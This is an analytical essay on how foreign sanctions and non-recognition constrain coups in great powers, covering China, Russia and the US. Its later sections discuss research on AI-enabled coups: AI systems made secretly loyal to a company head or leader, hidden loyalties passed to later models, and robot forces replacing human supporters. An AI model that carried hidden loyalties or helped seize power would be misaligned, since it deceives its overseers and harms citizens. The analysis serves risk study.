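Suppose outsiders control 40 per cent of the value of holding power in a poor state and 5 per cent in a great power. If they withdraw all of it, the value of a successful coup falls from 10 to 6 for a plotter in the poor state. That is below his break-even value of 8, so he gives up. In the great power it falls only to 9.5, so the plotter there goes ahead. These percentages are invented, but several features of great powers keep the real share low.

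### What protects a great power

The UN Charter lets each permanent member of the Security Council veto binding sanctions. The veto also protects its membership, because the General Assembly can suspend or expel a state only on the Council's recommendation. But plotters could use the veto only if their own ambassador held the country's seat. The Council, like the General Assembly, lets a representative whose credentials are disputed keep his seat and vote until it decides the dispute. An American ambassador who refused to serve a government installed by a coup could therefore cause that government trouble for a while.

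Great powers also belong to no regional body stronger than themselves. The Organization of American States could in theory suspend the United States, but the country provides about half of its regular budget. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, so it can no longer threaten Russia with expulsion. China belongs to no regional organisation with a rule against coups.

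Donors can withdraw little from countries that receive hardly any aid, so they would have to restrict trade or finance, which hurts their own economies. Suspending aid, by contrast, saves the donor money, as Mertens notes in *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*. Mertens also argues that states are less inclined to impose sanctions on a stronger country because it is more likely to retaliate. Still, coalitions weaker than their target imposed 21 per cent of the sanctions in the data. Support from an international organisation should reduce the risk of retaliation, Mertens argues, but any permanent member of the Security Council can veto the Council's support.

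*Punishing the violators?* (Erickson 2019) examined whether governments spare countries they value from sanctions. It tracked which of 189 potential targets each of 22 arms-exporting states placed under economic sanctions between 1990 and 2005, or under arms embargoes between 1990 and 2010. Governments tended to impose sanctions over severe human rights abuse, conflict, nuclear weapons development and support for terrorism. But they punished far fewer violations than occurred, and valuable relationships discouraged them from acting. Erickson concludes that governments seem to accept that such relationships limit costly enforcement.

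Her study did not cover coups, so it supports the cost argument only by analogy. It also found that violations were rare despite weak enforcement, which suggests that something other than fear of material punishment restrains most governments. The same may be true of officers in great powers, who could have strong domestic reasons not to attempt a coup.

Control of a reserve currency protects the United States far more than it protects China or Russia. Other governments keep more than half of their foreign reserves in dollars, and the United States pays for imports in money it issues. A group that controlled the Treasury and the Federal Reserve could impose financial sanctions on its foreign critics. China has more than $3 trillion in reserves, much of it in dollar and euro assets that Western governments could freeze, though a freeze on that scale would disrupt their own markets.

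Sending in troops, as ECOWAS did in Benin, is too dangerous when the country has nuclear weapons. These weapons also give foreign governments a reason to stay in contact with whoever commands the arsenal. When Wagner's fighters marched towards Moscow in June 2023, Western governments called the mutiny an internal Russian matter. But nuclear weapons do not prevent other penalties. Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998, and after its coup the next year the Commonwealth suspended it and the United States applied its ban on aid. Pakistan was poor and heavily indebted, so outsiders had much to withhold.

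| Protection | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council veto | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regional body that could penalise a coup | OAS, by suspension only | None | None since 2022 |
| Aid that donors could withdraw | None | Very little | Very little |
| Exposure to a freeze of reserves | Low | High | High, as in 2022 |
| Nuclear warheads | Over 5,000 | At least 600 | Over 5,000 |

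### China after June 1989

On 3 and 4 June 1989, Chinese troops killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, as they cleared protesters from central Beijing. Foreign governments responded with several of the measures they later used against juntas, even though China's leaders had used force to stay in power, not to seize it in a coup. Europe's heads of government, meeting as the European Council (1989), stopped arms sales, suspended ministerial contacts and postponed new cooperation projects.

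Most of the measures ended within eighteen months. The American dates in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *China* (1997), the Japanese dates from the Los Angeles Times' *Japan to Extend $975-Million Loan* (1991), and the end date of the European measures from the same newspaper's *Premier Sees China's Planning Minister*.

| Measure against China | Start | Eased or ended |
|---|---|---|
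| American ban on arms sales | 5 June 1989 | Exception for four Boeing jets on 7 July 1989; otherwise still in force |
| American ban on high-level visits | 20 June 1989 | 30 November 1990 |
| Hold on World Bank loans | June 1989 | Gradually from early 1990 |
| Japanese loan freeze | June 1989 | November 1990 |
| Most European measures | June 1989 | October 1990 |
| American ban on export finance | 19 December 1989 | Waived the same day |

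The arms ban was the only European measure that remained, according to the Foreign Policy Centre's *The 1989 China Arms Ban*. Chinese leaders appear to have expected the rest to fade. Harry Harding, a China scholar quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Easing Sanctions on China* three months after the massacre, said their position was that "the world will come around".

The cost of sanctions to the countries imposing them helps explain why they were right. Zhang's *The EC as an offensive power (1989–1992)* finds that economic considerations forced the European Community to lift its sanctions. The United States never withdrew China's normal tariff rates, which mattered more to Chinese exporters than anything it suspended. Congress twice passed bills to attach conditions to those rates, and President George H.W. Bush vetoed both. American corporations were among those who opposed conditions,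 according to Brookings' *30 years after Tiananmen Square*. Bill Clinton supported conditions during his 1992 campaign, but *Engaging a State that Resists Sanctions Pressure* describes how a pro-trade coalition changed his mind in 1994.

China's veto also gave it something to trade. On 29 November 1990 China abstained, allowing the Security Council to authorise force against Iraq. The United States resumed high-level exchanges the next day. The timing suggests a bargain, though China had also lifted martial law in Beijing that January and released some prisoners.

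### Moscow in 1991 and 1993

In August 1991 the Soviet Union was a nuclear power with a UN Security Council veto, but it badly needed Western money. Foreign governments still reacted cautiously on 19 August, when the plotters announced they had replaced President Gorbachev. Brent Scowcroft, the American national security adviser, called it "an internal development", according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). The Christian Science Monitor's *EC Moved Strongly To Back Gorbachev* reported that French President François Mitterrand called sanctions "premature".

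Governments took a harder line the next day. Bush said the new rulers could not solve the country's economic problems without Western aid and would not get it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *All Economic Ties With Soviets on Hold, Bush Says* (1991). The European Community froze most of an aid package of about $1.15 billion but exempted $400 million in food aid. Japan withheld assistance, including a $350 million loan, and Britain suspended an $80 million programme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cutting Off Aid*. Canada refused to recognise the new government. On 21 August NATO (1991) made normal relations conditional on a return to constitutional rule. The European Community resumed its aid as soon as the coup failed, Stars and Stripes (1991) reported.

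This response shows that foreign governments will threaten a great power that depends on them. A longer confrontation would have tested their resolve, because European banks held much of the Soviet Union's $60 billion foreign debt, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). The episode is poor evidence that the threat worked, since the plotters knew how much aid their country needed and acted anyway. The coup collapsed mainly because troops would not attack the crowds defending Boris Yeltsin, president of the Russian republic.

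Two years later, on 21 September 1993, Yeltsin himself broke the constitution by dissolving the Russian parliament. This was a self-coup, because he already held office. The Constitutional Court ruled against him, and parliament declared his vice-president acting president. On 4 October tanks shelled the parliament building, and the official death toll from the fighting was close to 150.

Foreign governments could have threatened to withhold the Western money Russia still needed, but they supported Yeltsin instead. President Clinton backed him on the first day, and before the end of September Congress approved $2.5 billion in aid for the former Soviet republics. By contrast, the United States suspended most of its aid to Peru when President Alberto Fujimori closed the legislature in April 1992. Russia's size and nuclear weapons may explain the difference. But Western leaders also saw Yeltsin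 as a reformer whose opponents included communists and nationalists, and he had promised early elections. They might have been just as lenient with a similar reformer in a smaller country.

### Russia under sanctions since 2022

The sanctions on Russia since February 2022 are the largest trial of economic pressure on a major power. The United States, the European Union and their partners imposed them for the invasion of Ukraine, not for a coup. They froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half the total, and cut large Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. They also banned exports of advanced technology and capped the price of Russian oil.

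The Russian economy did much better than forecasters expected. In April 2022 the IMF predicted that output would fall by 8.5 per cent that year. It fell by a little over 1 per cent, then grew by more than 4 per cent in both 2023 and 2024 and by about 1 per cent in 2025. Military spending drove much of this growth, so the figures overstate how well ordinary Russians were doing.

Russia also found other customers. Its exports fell from about $590 billion in 2022, when energy prices were unusually high, to about $425 billion in 2023. But its trade with China rose from $147 billion in 2021 to about $245 billion in 2024, before falling to about $228 billion in 2025. The central bank reported reserves of about $755 billion at the start of 2026, up from roughly $640 billion before the invasion, but that total includes the frozen money, and the higher price of gold accounts for the increase.

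The strain on Russia's economy grew over time. The central bank held its interest rate at 21 per cent from October 2024 to June 2025 to control inflation, and the government's oil and gas revenue fell by about a quarter in 2025. Sanctions contributed to both, along with the cost of the war and lower oil prices. But after four years, sanctions had not removed President Putin or ended the invasion.

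Europe's gas purchases show how costs limit enforcement. The European Union bought about 45 per cent of its imported gas from Russia in 2021 and left gas out of its early bans. It did not adopt a law to phase out Russian gas until January 2026, and the law allows some pipeline imports until autumn 2027.

Foreign governments would probably impose lighter sanctions on a great power after a coup than after an invasion, because a coup threatens its neighbours less directly. But plotters who took power suddenly might inherit an economy more exposed to sanctions than Russia's. The Russian government had been preparing since the first sanctions over Ukraine in 2014, by building up gold and its own payment system.

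### Private flight

Investors, customers and companies can also penalise a coup, and nobody can veto their decisions. Great powers have far deeper ties to them than Mali or Niger does. Foreigners own more than $30 trillion of American shares, bonds and other securities. If they expected a government installed by a coup to seize property or ignore courts, they could start selling within minutes, before diplomats had even met. Plotters in a rich country could therefore lose more from investors and businesses pulling out than from official sanctions.

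Markets have forced elected leaders of powerful countries to retreat. Britain has nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the Security Council, yet investors sold its government bonds after Prime Minister Liz Truss announced large unfunded tax cuts in September 2022. She abandoned most of the plan and resigned within a month. In April 2025 President Trump suspended many of his new tariffs after the interest rate on ten-year American government bonds rose from about 4 per cent to nearly 4.5 per cent within days. But Truss's party could remove her and Trump's party faced elections, and coup leaders might worry less about being removed by their party or losing elections.

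The evidence from China after 1989 is mixed. In September 1989, the Los Angeles Times reported that American officials expected China to lose about $1 billion from tourism and $1 billion to $2 billion in foreign investment. The World Bank had suspended $780 million in loans. Private losses may have been larger than that official penalty, though the comparison leaves out Japan's much bigger loan programme. Private lenders were also partly following governments, since many commercial banks stopped lending after official lenders did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World Bank to Discuss New China Loans* (1990). The withdrawal did not last, as foreign direct investment in China went from about $3.4 billion in 1989 to slightly more in 1990 and about $11 billion in 1992.

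Russia's experience in 2022 shows how a government can contain such losses. The rouble lost over a third of its value against the dollar within two weeks of the invasion. The authorities raised interest rates to 20 per cent, stopped foreigners from selling Russian shares and made exporters convert 80 per cent of their foreign earnings into roubles. The rouble had regained its pre-war value by early April, helped by high energy prices and a collapse in imports.

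More than 1,000 foreign companies said they would leave Russia or reduce their business there, though many stayed. The government required those that sold to accept no more than half the market value, so Russian buyers acquired factories and shops cheaply. Coup leaders could reward their supporters the same way, in which case the companies' departure would make the country poorer but make holding power more valuable to the coup leaders.

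Capital flight by private investors is more likely to matter in the first days of a coup, before the plotters control the central bank and the stock exchanges. A financial panic in those days could persuade hesitant officers, officials and business leaders that the coup will fail. No great power has had a coup that tested this. When Soviet plotters attempted a coup in 1991, the economy was largely state-owned and had few foreign investors.

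## The argument that AI would free a regime from foreign dependence

Great powers can withstand foreign penalties because outsiders control little of what their rulers need. Advanced AI might reduce that control further by doing work that rulers now need other people to do. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power in which AI systems do work that formerly required many human supporters.

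### How AI could replace supporters

Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. A ruler with sufficiently capable AI might replace the people who would not cooperate. Davidson told Gultasli in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* that officials can question or delay an order they think illegal, but a leader could have AI systems programmed for complete obedience.

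The report identifies three dangers:

- A leader could make AI systems openly loyal to himself, for instance by insisting that military robots obey the commander-in-chief.
- The head of an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to him. Those systems would then build the same loyalty into later ones, some of which might end up controlling weapons.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

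Plotters would not need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene. The report uses "coup" more broadly than Powell and Thyne do, because it includes presidents who dismantle the limits on their own power.

Most of the safeguards the report recommends are domestic, such as training AI to obey the law, auditing it for hidden loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers and giving legislatures more oversight. The report says little about foreign trade or recognition. It also describes AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025. These systems would surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence, and could control robots that fully replace soldiers and manual workers.

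By 2026 AI software had moved closer to that description. Davidson told Gultasli in their interview that AI systems were approaching the frontier in mathematics, cybersecurity, software engineering and even basic scientific research, though they were still limited in many ways. Anthropic, an American AI company, had reportedly withheld its Claude Mythos model from wide release because it was exceptionally good at hacking. Software like this might help plotters break into military networks, but it could not replace soldiers on the street.

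### Three premises

The report does not set out an argument about foreign pressure, but its claims suggest one:

1. Foreign pressure works by withholding what a ruler needs: money, goods, arms and legal standing.
2. Advanced AI, together with robots, could supply these at home.
3. It could do so before shortages brought the regime down.

If all three premises are true, foreign pressure would no longer constrain the regime. But if AI could supply everything except one essential input, outsiders who controlled that input would still have leverage.

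### Foreign pressure and hesitant officers

The argument's premise is that foreign pressure works by withholding something, as suspension, aid cutoffs, sanctions and non-recognition do. This leaves out armed intervention, which attacks a regime directly, and the way foreign hostility discourages hesitant officers from joining a coup.

AI could weaken the deterrent effect of foreign penalties long before it could replace imports. A plotter with obedient robots needs fewer colonels to join him, so their expectations of how donors and neighbouring states will react matter less. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggests that controlling a tenth of an automated force could be enough if the other systems did nothing during a constitutional crisis. The plotter would then be more likely to succeed, so it would take a harsher penalty to deter him.

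To carry out a coup, robots would only have to replace enough soldiers to seize and hold the capital, whereas self-sufficiency would require AI to replace much of what the country imports. Foreign threats could therefore become somewhat less effective at preventing a coup, while sanctions could still damage the resulting government.

### What AI could supply at home

The case for self-sufficiency rests on cheap labour. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of human-level systems, if the systems used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does. It also cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to operate and could cost less than $1 once manufacturers mass-produced them.

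Cheap AI and robot labour could replace several things that juntas now get from abroad. A ruler with his own robot guards would need Russian troops less, and one whose factories could design and build drones would not have to import them. He would also need less money, because robots draw no salaries. A freeze on the government's accounts, like the one ECOWAS ordered against Mali, would therefore leave fewer armed supporters unpaid.

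But labour is only one of the things a country gets through trade. Robots can mine copper only where there is copper, and they need electricity, spare parts and chips, which depend on suppliers in several countries. A large country with varied resources could replace more of its imports than Mali or Niger could, so AI would probably give the most independence to states that foreign penalties already barely affect.

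### Oil states and AI companies

The report compares a government that lives on AI revenue with one that lives on oil or minerals. Researchers use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of resource-funded governments to become less accountable. A ruler who gets his money from oil has less need to tax his citizens, and so less reason to care whether they prosper. Forethought argues that citizens would lose influence in much the same way if governments could raise enough by taxing AI companies.

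Oil wealth frees a ruler from depending on taxpayers but makes him depend on foreign buyers, because most oil states produce far more crude than they can use. After Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, a British-led boycott almost ended its exports and deprived Mosaddeq's government of a major source of income. Such a loss does not always bring down a ruler. UN sanctions stopped nearly all of Iraq's legal oil exports from August 1990 to December 1996, yet Saddam Hussein stayed in power until the American-led invasion of 2003.

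AI companies also depend on foreign customers and investors. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, though the foreign share of its revenue may differ. That year, the Japanese company SoftBank led a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, another American AI company.

A group that seized power in the United States could lose many of these customers and investors within days. It would still control the country's data centres and could sell to American customers. But it would have less money to build more centres or replace worn-out equipment, and Chinese companies might take over its foreign business.

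Unlike crude oil, AI can work for a government directly, for example by guarding a palace. If foreigners refused to buy a regime's AI, the regime would lose income but would still have the work its AI systems do. The comparison with oil therefore fits today's AI companies better than it would fit a regime whose AI already ran its army and factories.

Even advanced AI may be worth much less without foreign partners. In a later essay on middle powers for Forethought, Davidson points out that companies must combine AI with factories, manual labour, specialist knowledge, suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If several AI companies also compete on price, the owners of those factories and brands could keep much of the gain. This is the optimistic case for other countries, though, and Davidson expects that by default the United States will become economically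 dominant, perhaps producing 99 per cent of world output.

### What AI could not produce

Legal standing depends on other people's decisions, so AI cannot create it. However capable its AI, a regime could not give itself a seat at the United Nations, make other governments accept its ambassadors, grant itself the right to sue in foreign courts or release reserves that a foreign central bank had frozen.

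The regime could also do without some of the other benefits of recognition. A government that builds its own weapons does not need foreign export licences, and one with a robot army does not need to invite foreign troops. Foreign loans would matter less if AI rapidly increased domestic production, although the regime might still need foreign currency for imports.

How much a regime would still need other countries depends on its plans. The Taliban have governed Afghanistan for five years without control of the country's UN seat or frozen reserves. A regime that planned to support itself by selling AI services abroad would have more to lose, because it would need foreign courts to enforce its contracts and foreign banks to accept its customers' payments.

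### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Foreign penalties can cause shortages within weeks, as they did in Niger, so a regime would have to develop substitutes before its stocks ran out or its supporters deserted. Some researchers expect AI to speed up technological change enough to make this possible. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI that can accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Davidson told Gultasli there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a runaway process, in which AI systems build ever more capable ones, would occur within five years.

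In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce almost all of the world's output without attacking anyone. Economies have usually grown roughly exponentially, meaning their percentage growth rate stays about the same as they get larger. If the American and British economies both grow at 2 per cent a year, the American one stays about eight times as large.

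Davidson argues that this could change after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, by which he means AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work. At present a country can use extra output to build more machines, but it cannot quickly produce more workers. With AGI it could build more workers too, and they would produce more output, so growth would speed up as the economy expanded.

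The simplest model of this makes the growth rate proportional to the size of the economy. If Y is output and k is a constant, the growth rate is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Output at time t is then

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start. The formula follows from the growth rate because 1/Y falls by the same amount, k, in each unit of time.

Suppose two economies start at 60 and 40, do not trade with each other, and have k = 1/6000. The larger one initially grows at 1 per cent and the smaller at about 0.7 per cent.

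| Time (t) | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share | Larger economy's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 1% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% | 2% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 10% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 100% |

At t = 100 the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, so it cannot describe a real economy for that long. Davidson accepts that growth would eventually stop at the limits of technology, after which other countries could catch up. He suggests that the leader might make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space first.

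Most of the gap opens late. The larger economy's share rises by seven percentage points in the first 50 units of time, but by 12 points in the nine units between t = 90 and t = 99. The formula leaves the length of a unit undefined. If a unit is a year, the larger economy would take 50 years to go from 60 to 67 per cent, which is too slow to help a ruler whose imports have just stopped. If it is a week, the whole process would take less than two years.

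Davidson says that for one country to outgrow the rest, its output would have to double every couple of years, and he thinks technology might eventually allow it to double within weeks. But he expects that soon after AGI arrives, factories, machines and robots will take about a year to double. At that pace, a regime that lost its imports would have to survive for months mainly on the equipment and stocks it already had.

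### Davidson's conditions

Real countries trade and copy one another's technology. Once Davidson allows for this, he concludes that a country could outgrow the rest only under demanding conditions:

- It must produce more than half of world output. The United States produces about a quarter, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar gain could take the American share to about 70 per cent.
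- It must tolerate a short-term loss. No country makes everything it needs, and in one of his examples a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. The leader might accept this if it expected rapid growth to make up the loss, or it might withdraw from trade gradually.
- It must keep its technology from spreading, because copying an invention is easier than making one.

Davidson suggests that a small group that had staged a coup might be able to stop technology from spreading abroad. American companies compete to sell their products to other countries, and Americans who value trade and democratic allies would resist a ban. A group that had automated the government and the economy with obedient AI could block the sales anyway. In the AXRP interview, Davidson adds that a dictator could make AI companies charge foreigners extortionate prices, which competition would normally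 prevent.

A coup could make the other conditions harder to meet. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, but democratic allies might refuse to stay in an economic bloc with a government that had just overthrown an elected one. The short-term loss would also come while officials and business leaders were still deciding whether to support the new rulers.

Sanctions would affect these conditions in opposite ways. If foreign governments stopped buying the regime's robots and AI services, they would help it keep its technology from spreading. But the regime could no longer withdraw from trade gradually, and those governments could stop buying when the loss would hurt it most.

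Davidson calls the essay speculative and its conclusions tentative. He is least certain about the spread of technology. A government would struggle to stop all hacking and spying, or to prevent foreigners from taking apart a robot they had bought. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Davidson also expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. He leaves out the possibility that countries would use force to stop another from pulling ahead.

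### Copying, catching up and ordinary growth

Some critics think Davidson overestimates how much copying would help countries that are behind. If AI made the leader's research a hundred times faster, human engineers elsewhere would still need months to take a new product apart and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Human spies would also find out less if AI systems did most of the secret work. This objection is strongest if only the leader has advanced AI. Countries with slightly weaker AI, or with access to the leader's systems, could speed up their copying too.

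Some countries have caught up quickly with richer ones, while others have fallen further behind. Japan and China grew rapidly in the twentieth century by adopting existing technologies. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, points out that Mali's output per head was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is now about a twenty-fifth. RAND, an American research organisation, says that rivals could erode an early lead in AGI by investing and imitating, or the leader could entrench itself permanently.

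Other critics object that a huge economy would not let one country dominate another that has nuclear weapons. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States still cannot dictate to Russia. But a regime only has to meet its own needs to escape other countries' economic pressure. It does not have to dominate or outgrow them. A country with a tenth of world output could in principle meet its own needs while falling further behind the rest, so Davidson's conditions are stricter than the argument about foreign dependence requires. The exception is the condition about short-term loss, because any regime that lost its trade would have to survive that loss.

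Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. A sceptic in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a published debate about AI and growth, notes that the American economy has grown by about 2 per cent a year for more than a century. Electricity, the chemical industry and computers transformed daily life in that time but hardly show on a chart of growth. The other side replies that AI could be different if it can substitute for human labour, because standard growth models then predict much faster growth, at least for a while.

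If the sceptics are right, a ruler might still use AI to replace soldiers and officials, but he could not expect rapid growth to replace his imports. An economy growing at 2 per cent a year takes about 35 years to double.

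## What an AI-based regime would still need from abroad

An AI-based regime is a government that gets its labour, security forces and revenue mainly from AI systems and robots it controls. Those systems would run on chips in data centres, and no country can make such chips alone. According to Forethought, if the United States ended trade, it would have to rediscover what one Dutch company knows before it could make more chips. A regime that was cut off would still have its existing chips, so the effect would depend on how long they last and what the regime needs them for.

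### Who supplies the hardware

| Input | Main suppliers | Guide to replacement time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | American companies, led by Nvidia | Two to three years for a new chip |
| Fabrication | TSMC, in Taiwan | Over four years for TSMC's first advanced plant in Arizona |
| Lithography machines | ASML, in the Netherlands | Ten years or more, judging by China's efforts |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea; Micron in the United States | About four years for an established company's new plant |
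| Minerals | China, for nearly all gallium and most refined rare earths | A few years to recover gallium at existing metal plants; often over ten for a new mine |
| Power equipment | Factories in Europe, East Asia and North America | Waits of two to four years for large transformers in 2025 |

Except for the lithography figure, these times are for companies that already knew the work and could import machinery. A country cut off from imports would probably take longer. It would also need all the inputs at the same time, since a new chip plant is useless without lithography machines.

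Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon. Only ASML sells the most precise kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, each of these machines has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers.

The forecast uses ASML's history to estimate when China could make chips commercially with its own EUV machines. The industry took 23 years, from 1997 to 2020, to go from its first EUV consortium to commercial production of these chips. Adding 23 years to the start of China's effort, which the forecast places between 2015 and 2021, gives 2038 to 2044. A second method matches China's 2025 prototype to the machines ASML was demonstrating in 2006 or 2008, and gives 2037 to 2039. For immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which are older and less precise, the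 same methods point to the mid-2030s.

One company's history is weak evidence for a forecast. China already knows which approaches failed, and it has hired former ASML engineers and bought second-hand parts. TrendForce (2025) relayed a Reuters report that China's prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for chips by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic. The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* reports that in October 2026 a Chinese start-up announced an EUV light source of just over 15 watts, while commercial machines need roughly 500. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within a decade.

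China may be ahead of the forecast on the older DUV technology. *China reportedly starts making homegrown DUV chipmaking tools* (Chen, 2026) reports that China has started producing immersion machines domestically. But the forecast is about using them at scale to make advanced chips, which usually comes years after the first machines.

A regime in the United States would start from a better position than China. TSMC and Intel already make advanced chips in Arizona, and ASML's light sources come from Cymer, its California subsidiary. The regime might also have AI that speeds up research. AI Futures Project expects AI to help with software and simulation, but physical experiments to remain a bottleneck. To end its dependence on foreign suppliers, the regime would have to finish a decade or more of such work before its existing chips wore out.

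### Running old chips and keeping up

If 5 per cent of a regime's working chips failed each year and it could not replace any, about 86 per cent (0.95³) would still work after three years.

Meanwhile, the regime's rivals would keep building AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold each year between 2019 and 2025. About half of that growth came from using more chips and half from using better ones. The table assumes that the regime and its rivals start at the same level and that the trend continues.

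| Years after the cutoff | Regime's computing power | Rivals' largest cluster | Regime as a share of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 95 | 250 | 38% |
| 2 | 90 | 625 | 14% |
| 3 | 86 | 1,563 | 5.5% |

Over three years, the regime loses only a seventh of its computing power but falls to roughly a twentieth of its rivals' level. Even if no chip failed, it would fall to 6.4 per cent of that level, so nearly all the relative decline comes from its rivals' growth.

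The 5 per cent rate is an assumption, and measured rates vary widely. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports that eight devices had to be replaced in a year in a cluster of 128 second-hand Nvidia chips, or about 6 per cent, though only one of the eight was an AI chip. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, uses a rate of about 30 per cent a year, at which only a third of the chips would survive three years. That figure comes from Titan, an American supercomputer whose chips lasted 2.8 years on average. But in Titan's best-cooled section, over 95 per cent were still working after three years, as Goedecke notes in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*. Good cooling and a stock of spares could therefore matter a great deal to a regime cut off from foreign supplies.

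Companies usually stop using chips for their most ambitious work before the chips wear out. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, found a median of 3.9 years between a chip design's release and the last leading model trained on it, based on five recent designs. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that an old chip can become uneconomic where electricity is scarce, because a new one does far more work with the same power. A regime that could not buy new chips would have no reason to retire the old ones.

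A cutoff would weaken a regime's position abroad long before it weakened its control at home. Systems that monitor phone calls, process taxes or direct guards do not have to match the best models in other countries. If computing power ran short, the regime could shut down consumer services first.

Robots and drones would be a bigger problem, because their moving parts and batteries wear out and some would be lost in fighting. Military weakness could eventually threaten the regime at home too, if rivals with much better AI learned to break into the networks that controlled its robots.

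The table is also too pessimistic for a regime in the United States, because its rivals would lose American chip designs. Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the AI supercomputer performance in their data in early 2025, and China 15 per cent. If American performance shrank by 5 per cent a year and everyone else's grew 2.5-fold a year, the rest of the world would overtake the United States in a little over a year. But that growth rate is for the largest machines, not each country's total, and the data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. Without new Nvidia chips, other countries would probably take much longer.

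### American chip controls on China

The closest real test of a chip cutoff is the American attempt to keep advanced chips from China. It began in October 2022 and aimed to limit China's military use of the chips and its development of advanced AI. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell China an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine.

The controls opened a large performance gap in the hardware that Chinese companies could legally buy. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) puts the gap at 23.6 times and calculates that proposed rule changes could reduce it to about 3.5 times.

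In January 2026 the United States relaxed its export rules and began to consider individual applications to sell China the H200, a chip two generations behind Nvidia's best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists conditions including outside testing and a cap on shipments at half the number sold to American customers for domestic use.

This time China's own government held up the trade, because it wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries in August. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter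 the mainland. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the chips, but did not explain why.

Chinese companies also used chips that they could not legally import, and some rented them in foreign data centres. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, the United States issued a rule against such remote access on 16 November 2026, and the president of the Chinese company Tencent said the rule "sets everyone back in China". The newspaper also describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that the developers trained these models on Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China, but cannot show whether a developer smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

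China's own output of AI chips has grown but remains limited. Huawei, its leading designer, reportedly planned in late 2025 to make about 600,000 of its main model in 2026. That is about as many as the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, and Huawei's chips are less powerful. Chinese plants can make chips at the 7-nanometre level, which TSMC reached in 2018, while TSMC now produces at 2 nanometres. To expand 7-nanometre production, Chinese plants still need Dutch DUV machines, of which China imported about 180 between 2021 and 2024.

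Chinese AI models are much closer to their American counterparts than Chinese chips are. An estimate from early 2026 put the models' average lag since 2023 at about seven months. Supporters of the export controls can argue that China would have caught up without them. Critics can reply that a lag of months is a small gain from four years of restrictions, which also gave China a reason to build its own industry.

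Neither side can prove its case from the lag alone, because Chinese developers were never fully cut off. China's experience suggests that chips get through an embargo when many companies have reason to evade it. A regime that had just seized power would find an embargo harder to withstand if suppliers acted together, since it would have had less time than China to stockpile machines and train engineers.

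### Regimes with and without their own models

A group that seized power in the United States would control the most capable models and most of the data centres, but would depend on Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea for new hardware. Those suppliers also depend on the United States for customers, design software and parts such as ASML's light sources. The regime could therefore retaliate against sanctions, adding to the losses that countries usually bear when they impose them. A group that seized power in China would lose less from a cutoff, because foreign suppliers already withhold their best equipment from China.

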